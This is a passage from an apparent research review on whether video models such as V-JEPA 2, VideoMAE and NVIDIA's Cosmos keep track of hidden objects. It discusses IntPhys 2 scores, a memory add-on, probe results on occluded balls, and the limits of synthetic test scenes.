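Compared with its predecessor, IntPhys 2 has longer occlusions, more realistic scenes and moving cameras. Bordes and colleagues report that V-JEPA 2 falls from 87.2% on the old test to 57.5% on the new one, while people score 96.4%. They name the greater demand on memory as one likely cause, but the other changes could also be responsible. The box training didn't help here; scores were 51–54% both before and after it.

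Yuan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *HERA*, suspect that V-JEPA 2's predictor relies too heavily on recent frames, which dilutes early evidence. They left the model unchanged and added a small memory module that stores early tokens and feeds them to the predictor. Overall accuracy on IntPhys 2 rose only from 52.57% to 54.35%, which suggests that limited access to early frames is at most a small part of the problem. The gain was much larger, from 46% to 63%, for objects that change their appearance in front of a fixed camera. But those percentages fit a group of 52 pairs, which would make the gain nine pairs, and the researchers chose the best context length for each group.

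### VideoMAE and Cosmos

Xie and Alanwar adapted the test to two other kinds of model. VideoMAE, which fills in missing pixels instead of tokens, kept almost nothing of the hidden ball. Its larger version could draw the largest ball for 0.3 seconds, and the smaller versions couldn't draw it at all. When the ball was a single flat colour, the test also found a ball in 73–100% of control scenes, where the model had never received a visible one, because VideoMAE's training target makes every flat surface look alike. These false readings mostly disappeared when the researchers switched to a chequered ball.

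Cosmos, made by NVIDIA, predicts a video piece by piece from the past alone. The test compared how likely Cosmos rated a ball and an empty space when a box opened. Compared with scenes in which the ball had left the picture, Cosmos strongly favoured the ball if the box had stayed still, in 97% of scenes after one second and 87% after two. If the box had moved, it favoured the ball in only 53% and 23%.

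A weaker control would have hidden this failure, because the moving box seemed to contain a ball in at least 90% of scenes when compared with a box that had never held one. Having seen a ball apparently made Cosmos predict one somewhere, but not in the box. The difference in results between stationary and carried balls also fits Ma and colleagues' finding that generators rarely continue an event while it is out of view.

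### How far the results reach

All the curves for hidden balls come from one renderer, with a single row and a single speed. With 60 scenes, a score near 50% is uncertain by about 13 points either way. Xie and Alanwar haven't run the test on real videos of occlusion, and they say that until someone does, the rapid loss of a moving ball is a finding only about synthetic scenes. They also didn't measure whether the extra training weakened the model's other abilities.

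They also did not test V-JEPA 2.1 or the version of V-JEPA 2 that plans robot movements. According to *OccJEPA* (2026), V-JEPA 2.1 also trains on the visible tokens, with weights that depend on their distance from the hidden ones. This could increase or decrease how much the predictor takes from its surroundings.

For a further experiment, Xie and Alanwar would first choose a model with built-in memory, such as a slot-based tracker, to show how high a good tracker can score on their test. Their trained predictors reach 100%, but those predictors were trained on scenes from the same renderer as the test scenes. On that renderer, even the predictor trained on randomly jumping objects predicted that a stationary ball was present in at least 88% of scenes, so a high score could also come from copying the last view.
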